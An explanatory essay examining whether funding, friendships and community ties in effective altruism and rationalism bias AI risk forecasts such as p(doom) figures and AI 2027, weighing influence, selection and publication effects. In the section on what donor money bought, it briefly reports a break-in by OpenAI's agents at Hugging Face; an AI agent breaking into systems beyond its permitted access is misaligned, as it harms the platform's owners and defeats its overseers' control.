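# Do authors' ties to advocacy communities bias AI risk forecasts?

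## What AI risk forecasts are, who makes them and what bias would mean

An AI risk forecast is a stated probability, date or scenario for serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI), or for the AI capabilities that would make such harm possible. Many of the forecasts that journalists and politicians quote come from people with ties to an advocacy community, a network of people and organisations that campaigns for a shared cause. Here the cause is preventing an AI catastrophe, and the main communities are effective altruism and the rationalists. Critics say these ties inflate the forecasts, while defenders say the forecasters were worried about AI before they formed the ties. The dispute reached national politics in September 2026, when officials in the Trump administration began to attack effective altruism by name, as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new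 AI bogeyman* (2026).

### Probabilities, dates and scenarios

The shortest forecasts give only a probability of catastrophe, which people in the field call p(doom). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observed that the term has suddenly become mainstream. Evan Hubinger is head of alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In September 2026 Hubinger wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post and objected that no data support the number.

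Hubinger named an outcome and a period, but many people who give a p(doom) name neither. Scribner (2026) found in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome", which looks like Hubinger's figure but is a different quantity. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, gave 10% to 20% in August 2026 and told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

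Other forecasters give a date for a capability. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a delay caused by a government slowing AI development would not prove it wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had earlier put only a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. The biggest reason for the group's change was an estimate by METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as it used to.

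A date like this becomes a forecast of harm only with a further premise, that the companies are not on track to make such a system safe. Lifland and colleagues go on in the same post to call for a pause. Anyone who honestly believed the date and the premise would want a pause too, so the call for one doesn't show that the forecast is biased, though it may make some readers suspicious.

Scenarios are the longest form of forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed story of AI development from 2025 through 2027, with numbers and two alternative endings. They called it their best guess and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), but that their median dates were somewhat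 later. On the website for *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project summarized *AI 2027* as predicting that the race between companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

Not every scenario is a forecast, though. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents its scenario, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, as a recommendation, so scoring it as a prediction would be a mistake.

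A forecast of the probability of extinction within ten years can't be scored for most of that time, and if extinction happens, no one will be alive to score it. Forecasts that give dates or describe scenarios can be compared with events sooner. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, reported an error in the opposite direction in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

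### The communities and their money

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare were early causes. AI safety later became a major one, especially among "longtermists", who hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Techdirt's hostile account of that shift, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, portrays the charity work as the bait. Many members have since taken jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because, according to Forlini, they believe AI could bring great benefits and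 great harm.

The rationalist community grew up in the late 2000s around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and the web forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky was warning about AI from the start. Members of the community try to reason better, often by putting explicit probabilities on their beliefs. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is among the community's best-known bloggers. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) describes rationalism, EA and longtermism as overlapping subcultures that developed from shared traditions.

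Neither community has a clear boundary. Scribner cites Time magazine's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep EA ties, and adds that neither Dario Amodei nor the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Anyone comparing insiders' forecasts with outsiders' must first decide whether to count Anthropic as an insider, and that choice could change the result. People outside these communities also worry about AI. Gage, in *AI Factions*, maps six political camps, one of which cares less about predicting AI than about who will hold power over it.

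There is an innocent reason why EA in particular turns out so many numbers. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, argue that claims to technical expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their giving, and they study the movement's habits of ranking and measuring. In a ranking of causes a probability does real work. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a sample of the arithmetic in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026): if some piece of research lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, then with more than eight billion people alive the expected number of lives saved would be

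$$0.001 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 8{,}000{,}000.$$

People who choose causes this way need a numerical estimate of the risk, while others may never write one down, however worried they are.

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who have given over $1 billion through it to causes linked to EA, according to New Humanist. The organization also reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, so it has funded AI development as well as safety work. Sam Bankman-Fried was another large donor until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. A critic writing in Compact magazine puts the 2025 spending of six EA-aligned grantmakers at $1.25 billion.

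### What ties an author can have

Each tie below is a conflict of interest, a circumstance that could sway a judgement, whether or not it did.

Grants and salaries are the easiest ties to see. A research institute funded by a donor who is worried about AI has a reason to keep the donor worried, and its employees have a reason to avoid conclusions that would threaten their jobs. Equity, meaning shares or options in a company, ties its holder to the company's value, and it is far from obvious whether a warning about AI raises or lowers that value. Some people give up their equity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of AI and, as Winnerman reports in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (2026), gave up stock options to do so.

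Friendship doesn't appear in financial records, but psychologists take it seriously as a possible source of bias. The handbook chapter *Motivated Thinking* lists favourable beliefs about people we are close to among the conclusions we want to reach. If the danger from AI were small, an author whose friends have spent ten years on AI safety would have to conclude that those friends had largely wasted that time. Reputation can matter as much, because a forecaster who is famous for one alarming prediction has something to lose if it proves wrong.

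The last kind of tie is a public commitment to a view. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026, immediately announced a move from mathematics to AI safety, and by early September was founding an AI safety institute. By Gowers's account, Tsimerman was worried about AI before he began founding the institute, but the institute will now make it harder for him to stop worrying. Gowers accepted a place on its advisory panel even though he said he did not know how worried to be, which suggests that a person's affiliations are not a reliable guide to their beliefs.

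### Motivated reasoning

Critics who speak of bias mostly mean motivated reasoning, in which people reason toward a conclusion they want, usually without noticing. They seldom accuse anyone of lying. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the classic account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it may be, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Either goal affects which memories, rules and ways of weighing evidence the person uses.

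People with a directional goal, meaning a wish to reach a particular conclusion, search their memory for beliefs that support it and may combine these into new beliefs that support it further. They try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and have to give up the conclusion if they can't. Kunda writes that people therefore believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". Her example is a student who wants to expect academic success and so recalls past successes more readily than failures. The student feels objective, unaware of having consulted only part of what he or she knows.

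Because of that limit, a directional goal has little influence when evidence is plentiful. It can have much more influence on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, where evidence is scarce. If Hinton is right that every such number is a gut feeling, then a forecaster will find a wide range of numbers reasonable. An engineer who wants to think that the product is safe has as much room to lower the estimate as a campaigner who wants to think that the campaign is vital has to raise it.

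The direction in which a worried forecaster's wishes would bias an estimate is also less clear than critics tend to assume. The forecaster may well want to have chosen an important career and admirable friends, which pulls the risk estimate up, but presumably also wants to live to old age, which pulls it down.

Motivated reasoning differs from lying in that a liar knows the stated number is false. It differs from ordinary error in that it pushes conclusions in one direction, whereas honest mistakes with no common cause fall on both sides of the truth. *Motivated Reasoning as Bias*, a forum post about Kunda's paper, compares a directional motive to a badly calibrated scale, which is off in the same way every time. But consistent error does not prove a motive, because a poor method can also cause it. For example, somebody who extends a straight line through growth that is speeding up will come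 out too low every time. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s raised a version of this objection to the whole field. They argued that subjects who drew self-serving conclusions might simply have found those conclusions more plausible, given what they already believed.

Wanting to be accurate can reduce bias, within limits. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgements, or have them made public, relied less on an arbitrary starting number when they estimated probabilities. In related experiments, people were less biased if they learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgement, but not if they learned this afterwards, just before giving a verdict.

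### Three routes to the same gap

Suppose a foundation worried about AI funds an institute with ten researchers, and ten comparable researchers work at universities with no tie to it. A reader collects every published estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The institute's estimates average 20%. At the universities, eight researchers say 5% and two say 20%, an average of 8%. The researchers with ties give higher estimates on average, and this could have happened in any of three ways.

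An influence effect occurs when a tie changes what a person believes or reports. A selection effect occurs when the people who join, are hired or are funded already hold a belief, so the group leans one way even though nobody changed their mind. A publication filter occurs when findings that suit the cause are more likely to be published, attract funding or find an audience than findings that don't suit it.

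| Route | What happened at the institute | Published averages (institute, universities) | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence effect | Eight staff arrived believing 5% and moved to 20% after joining | 20%, 8% | Dated estimates that rise after people join |
| Selection effect | All ten believed 20% before the foundation hired them | 20%, 8% | Dated estimates that stay the same |
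| Publication filter | Eight staff still believe 5%; only the two who believe 20% publish | 20%, 8% | A private poll of all ten |

The reader sees the same numbers in every row, but the right correction differs. Without the foundation's effect, the average opinion of all twenty researchers would be 8% if the cause is an influence effect or a publication filter, and 14% if it is selection. Real institutions will usually combine these routes, which makes the correction harder to calculate.

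The same figures would also fit if the institute were right and a careful reading of the evidence supported 20%. In that case, the eight staff who changed their minds may have done so because they studied the problem full time, and the tie improved their estimates. Or the foundation may have hired people who had understood the matter early. Even the filtered reports would give the correct number, though by luck. So none of these routes is a bias in itself. Bias here means that estimates depart from what the evidence supports, in the direction the tie favours. A correlation between ties and estimates cannot establish that without an independent assessment of the evidence or knowledge of how things turned out.

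### Where the positions part

There are four competing positions on the real case. The most hostile is that the movement uses its money to manufacture alarm. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls this a "Doomer Industrial Complex". If Sacks is right, forecasters' risk estimates should rise after they receive funding. A milder criticism is that the forecasters are sincere but that recruitment and social pressure bias their estimates. In that case, insiders should give higher estimates than equally knowledgeable outsiders, and doubters should leave or keep quiet. Defenders say the forecasters were worried before the money came, which dated statements can confirm or refute for each person. Others point to financial interests that pull in different directions. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry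 to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) faults the movement for its closeness to AI companies, and such ties could lead forecasters to understate risk as easily as to overstate it.

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that people can look up or measure. One is whether forecasters with movement ties give higher estimates than comparable people without them. Another is whether their failed forecasts tended to overstate the risk. A third is how much results differed between authors with and without a stake in the outcome in fields such as medicine, where researchers have made that comparison many times.

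## The claim that movement money produces alarming forecasts

Critics describe a funding loop in which a few rich donors came to fear AI and funded a field of research on the dangers they feared. That field trained and employed many of the people whom journalists and officials now consult as experts. These experts publish alarming estimates, which persuade donors to give more. Kevin Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, argued on X that the company's growth enriches a foundation that holds its shares and pays for warnings about AI, so the warnings get louder "independent of objective facts".

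A loop like this needs no liars, but it does need all of these premises:

1. A few donors supply most of the charitable money for work on AI risk. The funding figures support this.
2. That money trained, hired or paid many of the people who now count as experts on AI risk. The figures support this for many organisations, though not for the experts whom AI companies employ.
3. The same donors pay to put the experts' views before lawmakers and the public. Reporting on their grants supports this.
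4. The money made the experts' estimates higher than they would otherwise have been. The funding figures do not support this, because they contain no estimates.
5. Alarming estimates bring in more money. Funders do cite forecasts in their appeals, but the figures do not show how much the forecasts raise.

The conclusion that the forecasts are too high depends on both the fourth premise and the further premise that the higher estimates are less accurate.

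### Counting the money

The best-known counts come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped this funding since 2023 across hundreds of organisations, from university labs to blogs. According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a small group of donors that includes Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum's creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She concludes that the movement is "top down" and has no real grassroots.

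Her totals depend heavily on what she includes. One of her posts, preserved in the link collection *Test Information Space*, discusses two summaries of public data, with totals of $500 million and $883 million. Both left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Including it raises the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, more than doubling the lower one. Her total for October 2026 is reportedly about $2.88 billion, which adds transfers and projected commitments to past grants. Neither addition helps much in judging forecasts. A transfer can be counted twice, once when a large funder gives to a smaller one and again when the smaller one pays a researcher, and money committed for next year has not yet paid for any forecasts.

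Political groups publish far larger numbers. Lydia Moynihan of the New York Post, in an article that bubbles.town excerpts, cites a Bull Moose Project report that puts the donors' spending so far at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion publicly pledged. Totals that count pledges can be very large because people at AI companies have promised to give away shares that have risen sharply in value. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile article, estimates that stock market listings could release well over $100 billion for philanthropy. People who promise to give away shares have not necessarily promised to spend the money on AI risk.

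Grants for AI safety alone also do not easily add up to the $5.9 billion. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects early estimates of about $9 million in total spending in 2017 and about $40 million in spending by effective altruists in 2019. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the most useful source for recent years, but its figures are rough and some money appears in more than one row.

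| Funder | Given for AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn's money) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Six smaller funders | about $30 million | about $50 million |
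| Sum | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's share | about 72% | about 56% |

Even if these funders had given as much in every year from 2020 to 2024 as they did in 2025, and all the money expected for 2026 had arrived, the total would be only about $5.1 billion. They almost certainly did not give that much in every earlier year. Either the Bull Moose Project counts causes other than AI safety, or the funders made a large amount of grants that they did not publish. The bulletin does omit Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants, but the organisation reportedly gave about $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, which limits how large those grants could have been that year.

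The totals are unreliable, but the funding is concentrated, as the main funder acknowledges. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving wrote that it and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. It added that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. Those grantees evidently see a risk in depending on one funder, but they may be worried about their reputation or budget, not necessarily their judgement.

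A table of donors also leaves out researchers paid by AI companies, such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, whose estimate is above 10%. Concentrated philanthropic funding cannot directly explain an estimate from someone with a corporate salary, unless the movement shaped that person's views earlier.

### What the money bought

Donors spent heavily on training people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over the past decade wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. This created a supply of staff for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Coefficient Giving describes much the same pattern as a success. It helped pay for MATS, a research programme which reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, and for BlueDot Impact, whose courses have trained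 more than 4,500 professionals.

Some grantees produce the evidence that others base their forecasts on. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, records $4,132,488 in general support for Epoch AI in 2025. Epoch publishes data on trends in AI, and newspapers, the UK government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited its work. Redwood Research investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. A reader who wants a second opinion on AI risk can therefore easily get it from an organisation with the same funder as the first. Agreement among organisations that share a funder, even honest ones, should count for less than agreement among unconnected ones.

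The money also reached Congress. In 2023 Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* found that Open Philanthropy funded advisers in congressional offices at the centre of AI policy, including all three Senate offices that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had picked to look into the technology. One interviewee called the money for such staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". An earlier Politico report described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government, as part of a wider network. Open Philanthropy had also given tens of millions of dollars to AI and biosecurity researchers at RAND, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and other think tanks. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), which quotes the earlier Politico report at length, called the route through Horizon laundering, but this is an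 accusation rather than a finding.

More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico that this network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. They may well have been right, because a senator whose adviser worries about extinction will hear more about extinction and perhaps less about discrimination by hiring software. But the network could have this effect without changing any adviser's estimate of the risk.

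Donors have also funded journalism and video. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time and the Guardian and pays their salaries. Its donors include Open Philanthropy, FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes a plan by a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement. ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reports that FLI gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk.

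This last grant comes closest to what critics suspect, because readers don't want independent forecasters to unify their messaging. But its stated purpose was to coordinate what people say in public, which reveals little about how anyone arrived at a probability. Spending of this kind mainly affects which estimates get published, and readers can correct for that by looking for estimates that nobody paid to promote.

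### What other causes and the industry spend

Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropy for limiting climate change, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. Coefficient Giving is a funder appealing for more donors, so it has a reason to make the field look poorly funded. Still, the comparison shows why a large total is weak evidence of bias, since few people would conclude that climate scientists exaggerate because donors spend billions on the climate. The number of independent funders a researcher can turn to after publishing an unwelcome result matters more, and on that measure AI safety looks more vulnerable to bias than its total funding suggests.

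The same funder also gives large sums to causes unrelated to AI. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving had committed $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028 to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Of that, $1 billion is for 2026, which matches the bulletin's projection of the organisation's AI safety spending that year.

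The AI industry has its own political money. By Gage's count, political action committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Committees with safety or populist aims, which want more regulation, spent $44.4 million of that, and the industry's side, which wants less, spent $27.9 million. But the industry has more in reserve. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the main pro-industry network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million.

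Some industry-friendly spending may not appear in election records. Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI group with a reported $100 million plan, is not legally required to name its donors. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of the group spending directly on federal elections. The industry's total effort is therefore harder to measure than that of the charitable network on the other side, which is fairly well documented.

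### From Sacks's post to the campaign of September 2026

In November 2025 David Sacks used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue on X that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic, and he blamed it on "propaganda money" from the movement's donors. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

That gap is poor evidence about the grants, because China and the United States also differ in their media, politics and recent economic history, any of which could affect how people feel about new technology. Comparing American opinion before and after a burst of donor spending would be more informative, but still hard to interpret if AI was changing at the same time.

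Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that scientific progress had drastically improved human well-being, that AI could do enormous good, and that it also posed "some unprecedented risks", a view that leaders in both parties shared. This is a fair answer to the charge of scaremongering, but it doesn't address whether grantees adjust their views to suit a funder with that moderate-sounding position.

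Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaire donors talk about. If the donors' money had produced the public's anxiety, it would presumably have produced more of the kind they share. Adelstein also argued that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". This second argument still holds, but the first has weakened, because a Politico poll in September 2026 found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

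Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. Ben Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) argued that an organised network had arranged the publicity. The government's campaign against effective altruism followed within days. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

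Forlini reads the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation, and reports that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the campaign began. Sacks has his own interests here, since two directors of Innovation Council Action are senior executives at his venture capital firm (Hashim, 2026, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*). By November the movement was trying to answer accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The officials talked about the movement's loyalties and tone, but gave no reason to think that 10% was too high.

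### The argument from ideology

Critics on the left often care less about the grants than about the beliefs behind them. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres grouped effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism with transhumanism and three related movements. They argued that these ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, and traced them to twentieth-century eugenics. In September 2026 Torres called effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and warned that Anthropic's stock market listing would bring the movement billions more.

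Salon (2024) charged that the people warning loudest about AI had helped to found and fund the companies building it, and that their papers, books and conferences had popularised the idea of artificial general intelligence. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and military AI while technology executives get rich.

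Gebru and Torres allege a different error from the one Sacks does. Sacks thinks the movement exaggerates the danger of a useful technology. If Gebru and Torres are right, the movement exaggerates the technology's power, and its hopes and fears are both inflated. Its members' forecasts of AI capabilities should then tend to come true late or not at all, which people can check without settling any question about extinction.

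Weiss-Blatt's own version of the claim is that effective altruists concealed their main priority. In Techdirt she draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who found that effective altruists spoke about global poverty to the public and new recruits while the core of the movement cared most about existential risk. The old forum posts that Weiss-Blatt quotes are fairly damaging. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the other causes mattered only to the extent that they drew people into "the actual plot". In 2015 Scott Alexander agreed that the movement should be "kind of quiet" about AI risk in public. However, a global health programme with $4.5 billion in commitments would be an extremely expensive way to hide that priority.

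If Weiss-Blatt is right about the concealment, however, the claim that money created the alarm becomes harder to defend. William MacAskill wrote in 2012 that, for anyone who took the arguments seriously, reducing existential risk was far more important than relieving global poverty. Open Philanthropy did not make AI safety a priority until 2016, and the whole field spent only about $9 million in 2017. If the movement's leaders were already hiding their belief before the grants arrived, the grants can't have caused it. Money may still have influenced people who joined later. A 2017 survey of the movement found that newcomers typically started with poverty and found AI more appealing the longer they stayed, which might reflect good arguments, social pressure or job prospects.

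### Whether the money moved the estimates

Weiss-Blatt comes closest to linking money with particular numbers when she discusses surveys. In *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, an episode of the podcast AI Inside, she criticised the annual AI Impacts survey, which asks AI researchers about risks including extinction, as part of a broader argument that safety organisations use questionable surveys to spread fear. A funder who pays for a survey with leading questions can get an alarming statistic without changing what any researcher believes. Another team could test this by rewording the question and putting it to similar researchers, and a large change in the answers would support her criticism.

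Forecasts do help to raise money. When Coefficient Giving appealed for more donors in 2025, it cited a survey of biologists, other experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The respondents had estimated that if an AI system matched top virologists on certain tests, the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would increase fivefold by 2028. An honest funder would cite such a survey as readily as one who was exaggerating, so the appeal doesn't show whether movement money inflates forecasts.

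Extreme estimates can also arise without movement money. In a December 2025 article, Weiss-Blatt observed that Stop AI, a protest group that said AI would kill everyone, had no foundation backing it. The group had four full-time members and described itself as poor. However, one small group can't show that grants have no effect on anyone else.

Direct evidence would have to link grants to forecasts. Researchers could ask all of a fund's applicants to estimate the probability of catastrophe before the funding decision and again two years later, and compare those who narrowly succeeded with those who narrowly failed. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a larger rise among the successful applicants would suggest that funding raises estimates. Smaller funds that take open applications could run this study fairly cheaply. It would be harder at Coefficient Giving, which usually finds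 its grantees through its own research. The organisation says it was long ago "convinced by the theoretical argument" that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so any high estimates among its grantees could be explained by it choosing people who already shared that view.

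## The claim that recruitment and social pressure skew a sincere community

A funder can tilt a field without changing anyone's mind by picking people who already share its view. Some effective altruists and rationalists worry that something similar skews their whole community. They think members are sincere, but that worried people join, doubters leave, friends reinforce each other's fears, and newcomers adopt the estimates of a few admired thinkers. These critics mostly agree that AI risk deserves attention, but they object to very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

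### Who joins and who leaves

People who find the case for AI risk convincing have a strong reason to change careers and work on it, while those who read the same case and put the risk at one in a million usually stay in their current jobs. These doubters may be neuroscientists who think today's methods can't reproduce what brains do, or policy specialists who expect companies to fix problems as they arise. A survey of AI safety researchers would miss their well-informed low estimates, so its results would skew high even if everyone answered honestly.

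Departures also push the average up. Suppose a community has 50 doubters who put the risk at 2% and 50 worried members who put it at 20%, for an average of 11%. If a fifth of the remaining doubters leave each year and no worried members do, about 16 doubters are left after five years and the average is about 16%. Effective altruists who care mostly about global health can leave easily, because a health charity will spend all its money on their cause.

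When doubters leave, the arguments they would have developed also go unwritten. An objection made in passing is seldom good, and a researcher who has spent ten years on AI safety will have an answer ready. If the doubter had spent ten years on it too, the objection might be much harder to answer. AI safety researchers can therefore win nearly every argument with outsiders and still be wrong. Defenders reply that people have been looking for flaws in the case for a long time, and that the thousandth argument on a subject matters much less than the tenth. That seems fair for general arguments, but less so for claims about AI systems that are only a few months old.

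People don't always need a high estimate of the risk to join the field, though. By arithmetic like Gowers's, an effective altruist who puts the risk at only 1% may still think the work worthwhile, which weakens the selection effect. Researchers would need to survey people who considered joining and decided against it to find out by how much.

### Friendship, status and early dates

Many effective altruists have an employer, a partner and most of their friends inside the movement, so a low estimate of AI risk can be unwelcome and awkward to express. Members also judge each other's reasoning partly by its conclusions, so a newcomer who isn't worried about AI may look naive.

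Some members have noticed that people tend to become more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, and suspect social pressure is the cause. But people who move there were probably more interested in AI to begin with, and once there they meet others who know a lot about it. A fairer test would compare them with people who planned to move but could not, for instance because they did not get a visa.

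Residential workshops give more direct evidence of influence. A co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills, later said that its staff also wanted to make participants afraid of AI and usually hid that aim. Another community member, who attended two of the workshops, found neither dishonest.

Outside the community, social pressure has often discouraged concern about AI risk, because the idea that AI will kill everyone sounds like science fiction. The community's defenders think ridicule has suppressed more concern than the community's enthusiasm has created. They were probably right ten years ago, but their claim is harder to believe today, when most Americans tell pollsters they share the concern.

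AI researchers have put social pressure on doubters too. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the time could not produce general intelligence, his AI colleagues at MIT were afraid to be seen having lunch with him.

Researchers can attract money by forecasting early dates as well as high risks. In 1982 Japan's government began a project to build intelligent machines, and American researchers used the fear of falling behind to win funds. Some American computer scientists later said privately that their colleagues had exaggerated the threat. In 2019 some rationalists argued that forecasts of human-level AI within 20 years had a similar bias. Some organisations kept their reasons secret, saying that publishing them would speed up AI, and the rationalists objected in particular that nobody could check these forecasts. The complaint about secrecy still holds,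 but the suspicion that the dates were too early now looks weaker, because forecasters such as Cotra have since found that they underestimated AI.

### Small choices that add up

An analysis can be biased even if every step looks reasonable. In the 1990s a consultant studied the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for the startup developing it. The company paid well but applied no pressure. About ten years later, the consultant reread the published paper and found that almost every choice slightly favoured the device. Peer reviewers had not noticed because each estimate was defensible.

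Forecasts of AI catastrophe are vulnerable to the same problem when they multiply several probabilities together. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and a neutral forecaster gives each a 60% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. A worried forecaster says 70% each time. Their answers are

$$0.6^6 \approx 0.047 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7^6 \approx 0.118.$$

No single answer differs by more than ten percentage points, yet the second forecaster's risk is two and a half times as high.

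If motivated reasoning is common in the movement, independent checks of its work should find errors that mostly favour the conclusion its members wanted. Internal critics have found some examples. The careers charity 80,000 Hours counted certain career changes among its successes in 2018. When Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, questioned some of the people involved, several gave the charity much less credit than it had claimed. An outside reviewer also judged ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global disaster, to be less cost-effective than its own analysis had suggested. These examples show that members of the movement can overestimate how much good their own projects do, but they don't show that members exaggerate the danger of AI.

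Errors can also lean one way without any motive. Suppose 20 causes all deserve a score of 10, and analysts' estimates miss by random, normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 15.6 on average. A movement that backs the cause it ranks highest will therefore tend to back one it has overrated, even if its analysts are neutral. This applies to AI risk as much as to charities, because a movement is less likely to prioritize a risk that its analysts have underestimated.

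### Many forecasters, few opinions

Few people can work through the whole case for AI risk, so most rely partly on someone who has. Suppose a newcomer's own reading suggests a risk of 2%, but the newcomer gives 10% of the weight to a respected researcher who says 80%. The result is

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 9.8\%.$$

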